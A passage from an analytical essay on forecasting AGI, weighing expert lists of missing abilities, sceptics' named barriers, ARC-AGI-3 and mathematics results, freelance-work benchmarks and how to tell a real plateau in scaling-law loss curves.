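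The example assumed strict arrows, meaning that a missing ability blocks those that depend on it, and the sceptic's argument requires the same assumption. Cremer and Whittlestone claimed only that their arrows show where progress on one milestone makes progress on the next more likely. On that weaker reading, a missing ability slows down the others without blocking them.

### What has happened to the 2021 list

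Cremer finished the interviews shortly before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, so the list records what experts thought was missing just before large language models became widely known. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to GPT-4 and GPT-5 show what happened to several of the items. In 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a summit in New Delhi that existing models fell short on continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, according to Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems*. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a news article from the same year, reports that a later OpenAI model led several benchmarks but had difficulty telling what it knew from what it didn't.

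| Item on the 2021 list | Position in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and reading comprehension | Reached | GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing |
| Mathematical reasoning | Reached | GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, and later models are better |
| Common sense | Reached, at least on written questions | GPT-4 already got full marks |
| Answering questions about images | Mostly reached | GPT-5 got half marks for perception and none for visual reasoning, but GPT-5.5 led on visual puzzles |
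| Hierarchical decomposition (breaking a task into smaller tasks) | Partly reached | Agents complete tasks with many steps, but Hassabis still listed long-term planning as a weakness |
| Efficient learning | Partly reached | Models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, but pretraining takes far more text than anyone could read |
| Uncertainty estimation | Remains | GPT-5 got no marks for avoiding made-up facts, and GPT-5.5 still had trouble |
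| Continual learning | Remains | GPT-5 got no marks for long-term memory storage, and Hassabis listed continual learning as missing |
| Conscious perception | Unknown | Nobody has an accepted test for it |

The items that models have reached are mostly skills that people use in writing, for which there is a huge amount of training data. The optimists were right about these items, since researchers did not need separate breakthroughs for grammar, reading and common sense. The remaining items mostly concern what happens after training ends, such as learning from new experience or following a plan for a long time. More text doesn't obviously supply those abilities, so the early successes are weaker evidence about them.

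Newer lists agree on much of what remains. Yarrow Bouchard's November 2025 forum essay, *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, has four items with close counterparts in 2021: hierarchical planning, continual learning, data efficiency and generalization. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to January 2023 and found that most systems completely lacked continual learning and long-range, hierarchical plans. They warned that many of their claims about AI's limits would probably be out of date within a year or two, but Hassabis listed much the same two gaps three years later, which suggests that these are harder than most of the items experts named in 2019.

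Reliability is on Bouchard's list but not among the 34 milestones of 2021, at least under that name. People probably notice unreliability most once a system is good enough to use for real work. Bouchard cites a 2023 interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who named reliability as the likeliest culprit if language models proved an economic disappointment. (Sutskever did not expect them to.)

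A short list can also contain more problems than it appears to. Bouchard illustrates data inefficiency with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 human games and then from 60,000 years' worth of play against itself. People learn efficiently in many different situations, such as starting a new job, learning to drive in a few dozen hours, or working out a puzzle's rule from two examples. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that "sample efficiency", another name for data efficiency, is a crude label for a tangle of such abilities. Researchers could reproduce one of them without making progress on the others.

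People who agree on the list can still disagree about dates. Bouchard thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that the remaining gaps will mostly need ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% on that definition's scale by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In the worked example, this disagreement would be about the entry marked "unknown".

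Events since 2021 also provide evidence about the arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that symbol-like representations would underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. Both skills arrived without any clear announcement that somebody had achieved the representations. Perhaps large networks learned them without anyone noticing, or perhaps the skills don't depend on them. Either way, the canary gave no usable warning, because people saw the skills before they saw the representations. A canary is useful only if somebody can test for it without relying on the abilities it is supposed to predict.

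The arrow from flexible memory to analogical reasoning also looks doubtful. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten for reasoning about unfamiliar problems but zero for long-term memory storage. If flexible memory means storage that lasts between sessions, models can do a lot of reasoning without it. The arrow could still be right if the term also covers knowledge from pretraining or text in the context window, but then current models already have some flexible memory, and it is unclear what reaching that milestone would mean.

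### Obstacles that nobody has listed

The main weakness of any such map is that it can contain only obstacles somebody has thought of. If AGI needs a sixth capability that nobody has noticed, the five-capability map makes AGI look closer than it is. The essay on Hassabis objects to his forecasts for this reason, saying he doesn't seem sure of everything that is missing. A map can also include obstacles that AGI doesn't have to overcome. The 2021 list includes conscious perception, which AGI may not need, and interpretability, which is about whether people can understand a network, not what it can do. A forecaster who treated both as strict requirements could predict a date that is much too late.

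A list of missing abilities is less likely to omit one that psychologists already know about if it starts from a theory of human cognition instead of experts' complaints about current systems. Hendrycks and colleagues started from such a theory, as did Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, who divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose comparing AI systems with people on each. This approach helps less with problems peculiar to machines, or with abilities so natural to people that nobody has thought to test them. There were also too few ways to measure general intelligence, so Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build tests for the DeepMind framework.

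An incomplete map is still useful, because it shows which results should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster accepts the five-capability map. A model that kept learning from ordinary use for months, without losing its old skills, should bring the forecast date much closer. So should an agent that did a varied job for a year using only written notes, since that would suggest the missing kind of memory isn't necessary. A higher mathematics score should matter much less, because no missing capability on the map depends on it. (It would matter more if better mathematics helped researchers, or AI systems themselves, to find the missing ideas.)

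The map can also help reveal an obstacle that nobody listed. If flexible memory arrived and long-range planning still had not improved several years later, planning must depend on something else, and the forecast should move to a later date. Without a map drawn in advance, people could easily dismiss the same failure as a delay.

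## Testing whether a named barrier is real

Some sceptics name the ability that they think current methods cannot produce, and several of these claims are now specific enough to check. A check takes three steps:

1. **State the barrier as a test and fix the pass mark in advance.** "AI cannot plan" has no pass mark. "No AI system will finish an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person" has one.
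2. **Work out what a pass would show.** A student who has seen the exam paper can pass without understanding the subject. Failures need the same scrutiny, because a student who understands the subject can fail for lack of a pen.
3. **Record what passed.** The possible entries are the methods in use when the sceptic made the claim, a modified version of them, and nothing.

Moving the goalposts, by dismissing a test only after a system has passed it, keeps a barrier on the list after it has been overcome. A test that doesn't measure what it is meant to can take a barrier off the list while it still exists. Both mistakes harm the record equally, and they are easy to confuse because a sceptic who rejects a test after seeing the result may be right that it was a bad test. The best evidence of which mistake was made is what the sceptic said about the test beforehand.

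### What LeCun, Marcus and Chollet think is missing

Yann LeCun thinks the missing capacity is a world model, a system that predicts how the physical world will change in response to an action. A machine with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of several courses of action and choosing one that reaches its goal. LeCun left Meta to build such systems at a startup called AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He also said that outside mathematics and software development, present AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already built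 up (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Mathematics and software development are large exceptions, but LeCun can accept them and still hold that language models will never understand the physical world.

Later that month, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study comparing a small model, trained on well-chosen data, with a language model 660 times its size. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they concluded that the small model formed a better picture of the world. That supports LeCun's approach as the more efficient route to a world model, but it doesn't show that language models can't develop one.

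Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, argues that they are reliable only on cases that resemble their training data. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who say AGI is already here confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. In late November 2026, Marcus still thought AI wasn't trustworthy enough for many applications, even after its successes in mathematics.

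This claim is hard to test because AI companies seldom publish their training data, so a sceptic can always suppose that a model succeeded because it had seen something similar. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on questions written after the training ended, or on questions that nobody had solved.

François Chollet, who created a series of tests called ARC-AGI, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A program that has practiced on millions of examples can be very skilled at a task, but Chollet is interested in how quickly it can pick up a new one. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his complaint that the race to build bigger models blurred this distinction. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, put the barrier in one sentence: "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." (Pretraining loss is a separate matter,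 since it measures how well a model predicts text.)

Chollet cut his estimate for AGI from ten years away to five because newer models showed signs of adapting to problems they had not seen before, according to AI Fire's *François Chollet just halved the AGI timeline*. In September 2026 he reviewed a draft of *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests. It calls OpenAI's new model a step change in capability and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't call it AGI.

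### ARC-AGI

Versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private set of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, and that each puzzle in version 2 was solved by at least two members of the public with no training. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on version 2, at $2.20 a puzzle. ARC Prize also verified a score of 54%, at $30 a puzzle, for a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers.

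Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to see how many actions people need. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and an AI system's score depends on how its own count compares. A player who learns the rules quickly wastes fewer moves, so the test is a fairly direct measure of learning speed, which is what Chollet cares about.

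At first the leading models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. A harness is the software around a model that determines what input the model gets, which tools it can use and what information it keeps between steps.

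The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, and it condenses long histories so that the important parts still fit. OpenAI had found out how much this matters about five weeks earlier, while investigating the low scores of a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth. (OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.)

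ARC Prize's results for Astra point to the same cause. The model can spend more or less effort on reasoning before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning effort helped Astra a lot when its earlier reasoning was discarded, but made almost no difference when that reasoning was kept. Under the standard harness, Astra was limited mostly by memory.

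The adapter only gives the model back its own reasoning and contains no information about the games. People also keep their memory between moves when they are tested. Both facts weaken the argument in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which treats the gap as a reason to doubt the higher score. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it is the same for every company's models, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win while deciding for itself what to write down. The standard score is better for comparing models, and the adapter score is better evidence about how fast Astra learns a new game. Neither has much to do with the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked, because the adapter only preserves what happens within a game.

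Before launching version 3, ARC Prize predicted that AI would still need more actions than people, even on games it could finish. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that the model had surpassed people on this measure, which means the barrier has fallen by the standard ARC Prize set in advance.

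It is less clear how much the pass shows. ARC Prize had said at the launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it repeated the warning in September. The games are small, they always respond to an action in the same way, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most situations in life. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Chollet had written in February that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted the test directly. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, the model had less to learn than a person who had never played one, and the action counts overstate how quickly it learns.

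The result also bears on LeCun's barrier. Astra's notes contained compact descriptions of where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in which order. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a separate program for each part of a maze game (the walls, the combat, the moving guards) and another to check its predictions against what happened. That is a world model, and Astra used it to plan. The flat claim that language models cannot build world models or plan is therefore wrong. But LeCun's claim is about the physical world, and modelling a game on a grid is very different from modelling a kitchen, even though both are called world models.

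### Mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled three problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades or longer.

- **Navier-Stokes (September).** The problem is whether the standard equations for the flow of fluids always have smooth solutions. An internal OpenAI model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra put it into a form that a computer could check, as described in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).
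- **The Riemann hypothesis (November 20).** The hypothesis, from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if each large number *x* had a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.
- **Matrix multiplication (November 24).** OpenAI's AI proved that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). Doubling the size of the tables therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

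These are good tests of Marcus's barrier in one respect, since nobody had written the proofs before and no model can have copied them from its training data. They also show how quickly a vague judgment can go out of date. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" and mentioned an attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude and Alpöge had a proof three months later.

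Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but cautions against reading too much into it. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that Claude could have done it alone. The proof also relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which people had spent years writing. Other fields have nothing like this. Marcus compares the achievement to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which didn't carry over to much else.

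The point about guidance is fair and applies more widely. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So the proof is strong evidence that AI can carry out a very long and original argument, but weaker evidence that it can choose the approach.

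Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods which depend on verifying each step would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and this has held up better than most predictions in the field. OpenAI's scores for Astra fit this pattern, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because the same kind of model that proves theorems also writes software and plays unfamiliar games.

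The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in August 2026. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he argued that even complete automation of proof would leave the deepest parts of mathematics untouched, including choosing which questions to ask. More statements fit on a single line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without considering the bad ones first.

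Ord also gives a way to measure how much of a discovery is already in the question. The answer to a yes-or-no question adds one bit of information, so when Riemann wrote down his hypothesis, he supplied all but one bit of the eventual theorem. Counting bits doesn't capture the difficulty of proving it, which is the hard part. The matrix multiplication question left more for the AI to supply, because it was open-ended and the answer was a number that most people did not expect.

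The other activity is opening new fields, such as probability theory or the geometry of curved spaces, which gave mathematicians the concepts they needed to state later questions. Ord points out that Euclid could have understood several of the great advances in geometry after an afternoon's explanation, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Mathematicians already had the necessary background knowledge, so a system that has read everything might still miss ideas of this kind.

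Ord wrote before the autumn results, in which AI solved the Riemann hypothesis and other problems without first having to show that it could pose its own questions, open its own fields, or do whatever else Ord has in mind. This doesn't refute Ord, who claims only that there is more to mathematics than proving, and who adds that AI may take over the rest very quickly. But it does show that a system can lack an important ability and still do things that seemed to depend on it, as happened with grammar and symbol-like representations.

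The proofs may also contain new concepts that nobody has noticed. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the proof and reconstruct them for themselves. Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but this is weak evidence because he wrote it only two days after the announcement.

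Ord's barrier doesn't yet have a pass mark. He says there is very little evidence either way, because nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions, and without one developers can't easily train a model to do it. Mathematicians could make a start by mixing questions from AI systems with questions from their colleagues, judging them without knowing which are which, and checking some years later which ones had led anywhere. Judging might be difficult if people and machines find the questions together. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the mathematician Ken Ono describes computers helping to uncover an area of mathematics that he thinks nobody expected to exist. (Whether skill at mathematics carries over to AI research is one of the things that forecasters disagree about.)

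### Paid work

Most jobs lack the clear questions and certain answers of mathematics. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in an October 2025 paper of the same name. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

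The same announcement gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, so a model that got nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 failed about four out of five freelance projects. This supports ARC Prize's warning and suggests that learning a small game quickly isn't enough for doing a job well.

Nobody set a pass mark in advance, so it is unclear whether 41.3% counts as a pass. The score is enough to refute the claim that agents cannot do professional work at all, but too low for an employer who needs every project done properly. The right mark for matching people is probably below 100%, since a second professional given the same projects would not always do as well as the first. It would be worth hiring other professionals to do the same projects to find out what that mark is.

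Freelance projects are also tidier than most jobs, because each starts with a description and ends with a finished product. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it are still odd experiments, such as those with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

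On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to settle the question of generality by betting on whether AI could do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges would decide the result.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
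| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI passes, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. At those stakes, Brundage's side of the bet is good only if the chance of passing is above about 91%. Ten separate systems would not count, and each task is limited to around a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the bet does not test LeCun's barrier.

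Reports conflict on whether AI has succeeded at any of the ten tasks. In a post from September 2026, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had. According to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, he credited Astra with one or two. The video game task and the proof task look closest. Astra learned unfamiliar games faster than most people, and it converted the Navier-Stokes proof for computer checking. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than most commercial ones, and the bet requires a system to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The tasks that forbid making things up most directly test Marcus's worry about reliability.

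Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence. Marcus had helped write the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. But when Nvidia's chief executive declared in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus cited the ten tasks instead. The charge is only partly right, because he and Brundage had both agreed to that list almost two years before Astra. Still, the list is a poor test of whether AGI is absent. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks to pass, and three of the ten call for prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries, so it must complete at least one of those three. Hardly any person could pass. A score of eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but a score of four or five would do little to show that a system lacks it.

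### Did reasoning models break a barrier or extend the old methods?

Most of these results came from reasoning models like o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The record depends heavily on how one classifies these models' use of reinforcement learning.

There is a good case for calling it an extension. Reinforcement learning was decades old, DeepMind had already used it on a huge scale to train AlphaStar, and OpenAI applied it to an existing language model. Some of the optimists Cremer interviewed before 2021 were right that reasoning would emerge, but they had expected it to come from larger networks with more data and compute.

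There is also a good case for calling it a breakthrough. Once this kind of training worked for reasoning, it brought far larger gains than more pretraining had. On version 1 of ARC-AGI, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%, while the reasoning model o3 scored about 76% in December 2024. Backpropagation is a close parallel, since its mathematics was also old by the time somebody showed what it could do. Reasoning models count as a breakthrough if the word means something that makes possible what more of the same could not, but not if it requires a new idea.

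The table shows what each answer does to the claims of the three sceptics.

| Claim | Evidence by the end of 2026 | Record if reasoning models are an extension | Record if they are a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet: pretraining has plateaued on true generalization | Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | The existing methods passed | A modified method passed, and Chollet was right about pretraining |
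| Marcus: models are unreliable outside their training data | Proofs of open problems, but failure on more than half of freelance projects | The existing methods passed in mathematics, and nothing has passed in general | A modified method passed in mathematics, and nothing has passed in general |
| LeCun: language models lack a grasp of physical cause and effect | Robots still struggle with ordinary housework | Nothing has passed | Nothing has passed |

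It helps to judge each claim by its wording and date. Chollet's claim is about pretraining, and Marcus's, from early 2025, is about pure scaling. Reinforcement learning counts as a modification of either, so both men deserve some credit. LeCun's claim is about language models in general, which include Astra, so he can't use the same defense. Cremer's experts were talking about deep learning, which already included reinforcement learning in 2019.

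If reasoning models are an extension of earlier methods, premise 2 of the numbered argument (current methods cannot produce X) was false for some of the abilities on the sceptics' lists. If they are a breakthrough, premise 2 was true until someone found the missing idea, which happened quickly and at a time nobody had predicted. That would support the view that such ideas can't be dated and undermine the view that they take a long time. Using both readings at once is inconsistent. Optimists sometimes count reasoning models as an old method, to show that current methods overcome barriers, and then as a new paradigm, to show that breakthroughs are frequent. A sceptic makes the same mistake by saying that pure scaling failed, as predicted, and also that nothing new has come along since.

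LeCun's barrier is the only one of the three with the same record in both columns, so a good test of it would be particularly useful. A test could put a robot in fifty homes it has never seen, ask it to do ten ordinary chores that nobody has trained it to do, and set the pass mark at the success rate of ten-year-olds. A failure might only mean that the robot had clumsy hands. To check for this, a person could try the same chores by operating the robot remotely. If the person succeeded and the AI did not, the problem would be the AI's understanding of the physical world or its control of the robot.

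## Reading trend data for signs of a plateau

Critics of search could tell that it would stall by working out how much computation each further step would need. Scaling laws allow a similar calculation for pretraining. They are fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size, data and compute, and developers use them to estimate how good a large model will be before paying to train it. Outsiders had few figures from the leading companies to compare with these formulas until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their own models' losses. OpenAI's record is especially useful because the loss stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then falls suddenly, so anyone can check what a forecaster would have concluded during the flat stretch.

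### How a scaling law works

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If "chocolate" gets 50%, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gets only 10%, the loss is about 2.3. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over every token in a test text.

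A common form of scaling law is:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

- *L* is the loss.
- *N* is the size of the model, in parameters.
- *D* is the amount of training data, in tokens.
- *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can be certain whether the next word is "chocolate" or "cheese".
- *A* and *B* set how much extra loss comes from having a finite model and finite data.
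- α and β set how quickly that extra loss shrinks as the model and the data grow.

The loss above the floor is the reducible loss. The formula does not include compute, but compute can be estimated from the numbers of parameters and tokens, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

Researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 and got 1.69 for *E*, 406 for *A*, 411 for *B*, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. However much a developer spends, it can reduce that loss by only about 0.25.

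Forecasters often simplify the law by relating reducible loss directly to compute. If reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.05, or 89%, of that loss.

| Increase in compute | Reducible loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

If a model has a loss of 0.90 and the floor is 0.50, ten times the compute brings the loss down to about 0.86. If a developer quadruples compute every year, the loss falls by about 0.027 in the first year. That looks almost flat on a chart, even though every model's loss matches the scaling law's prediction. A nearly flat curve alone is therefore not evidence that scaling has stopped working.

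Each further 11% fall in loss costs ten times as much as the last, which may be bad news for funders. Search programs had the same problem. But small falls in loss have sometimes come with large gains in ability.

A scaling law also describes only one training recipe. If researchers find a better network design or better data, the constants change and the curve shifts. Developers change their recipes all the time, so the losses of a company's models over several years don't lie on a single curve.

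### Three situations that look like a plateau

Loss can level off because the inputs have stopped growing. A company may run short of chips or money, its larger training runs may fail, or it may decide to wait. The scaling law still holds in these cases, and loss would fall again if the inputs grew. A chart of loss against calendar dates doesn't show whether the inputs grew, so Raschka wants to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis.

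Even that chart would need careful interpretation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations each, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's recent gains have come largely from better methods. The most informative chart would have a separate line for each training recipe, showing its results at several scales.

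Loss can also level off because it is near the floor. More compute would then barely reduce loss on that text, whatever the recipe. It is hard to establish that loss is near the floor because estimates of the floor are uncertain. When researchers at Epoch AI re-analyzed DeepMind's data in 2024, they estimated *E* at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference is about half of the reducible loss in the example above.

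A small error in a measured loss can cause a large error in the estimated floor. Suppose the model with a loss of 0.90 and a true floor of 0.50 is trained twice more, each time with ten times the compute of the previous run. The three losses are 0.9000, 0.8565 and 0.8177. The second drop is 89% of the first, and if every later drop shrinks in the same proportion, the loss approaches a floor of 0.50. But measuring the last loss just 0.001 too high gives a floor of 0.57, and measuring it 0.001 too low gives 0.39. Good estimates need many models, a wide range of scales and a large test text.

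In the remaining situation, loss keeps falling but the desired skill doesn't improve. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a proof works. If a model raises its probability of getting that token right from 40% to 80%, its average loss falls by only 0.0007. Better guesses about punctuation could reduce the loss much more without making the model any better at proofs.

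The relationship between loss and skill can also change suddenly. Du (2024) warned that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict every ability of models with lower loss, because some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain level. So a skill that hasn't improved over a range of losses may or may not improve as loss falls further.

| Situation | Data that would identify it | What might restart progress |
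|---|---|---|
| Inputs have stopped growing | Loss against training compute and number of tokens | More chips, money or data |
| Loss is near its floor | Loss of many models built by one recipe at widely different scales | A training goal other than predicting text |
| Loss falls but the skill doesn't improve | Skill scores for models with different losses but the same later training | Training aimed at the skill |

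Companies have most of this data and publish little of it. An outsider usually has release dates and test scores, which are compatible with all three.

### The limited stock of human text

Data is the input most likely to stop growing. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. People keep adding to that stock, but it grows far more slowly than training sets have.

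If *D* stops growing, the formula limits how far a larger model can reduce the loss. In the DeepMind example, the reducible loss consisted of 0.083 from the size of the model and 0.163 from the data. With the same 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could remove only the 0.083, about a third of the reducible loss, and the loss would stay 0.163 above its irreducible minimum.

Better data can partly substitute for more data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because losses aren't comparable when the training text differs so much. Changes in data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency over the period,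 and changes in the models for a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to roughly 44-fold.

The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer collections came from the whole web and used trained filters to pick out the most useful text. Filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only up to a point, because a developer who filters too strictly has to train the model on the same text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less strictly filtered collection.

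Patel and Han expect filtering to help large models less than small ones, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also note that better model designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, an effect their small experiments would not detect.

It is unclear how far synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from, can extend the stock of text. If it doesn't help much, the main source of progress in pretraining will run out. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this, but they did not test it. The shortage of text evidently hadn't stopped OpenAI by November 2026. But OpenAI's test text was code, which may be an easier case because a computer can run generated code and discard whatever fails.

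### Reports of a wall in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had leveled off. A month later he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to draw training data from.

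OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it underwhelming for its price. GPT-5 also disappointed people that August. In November 2025, Sutskever said on Patel's podcast that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to the "age of research", with much bigger computers.

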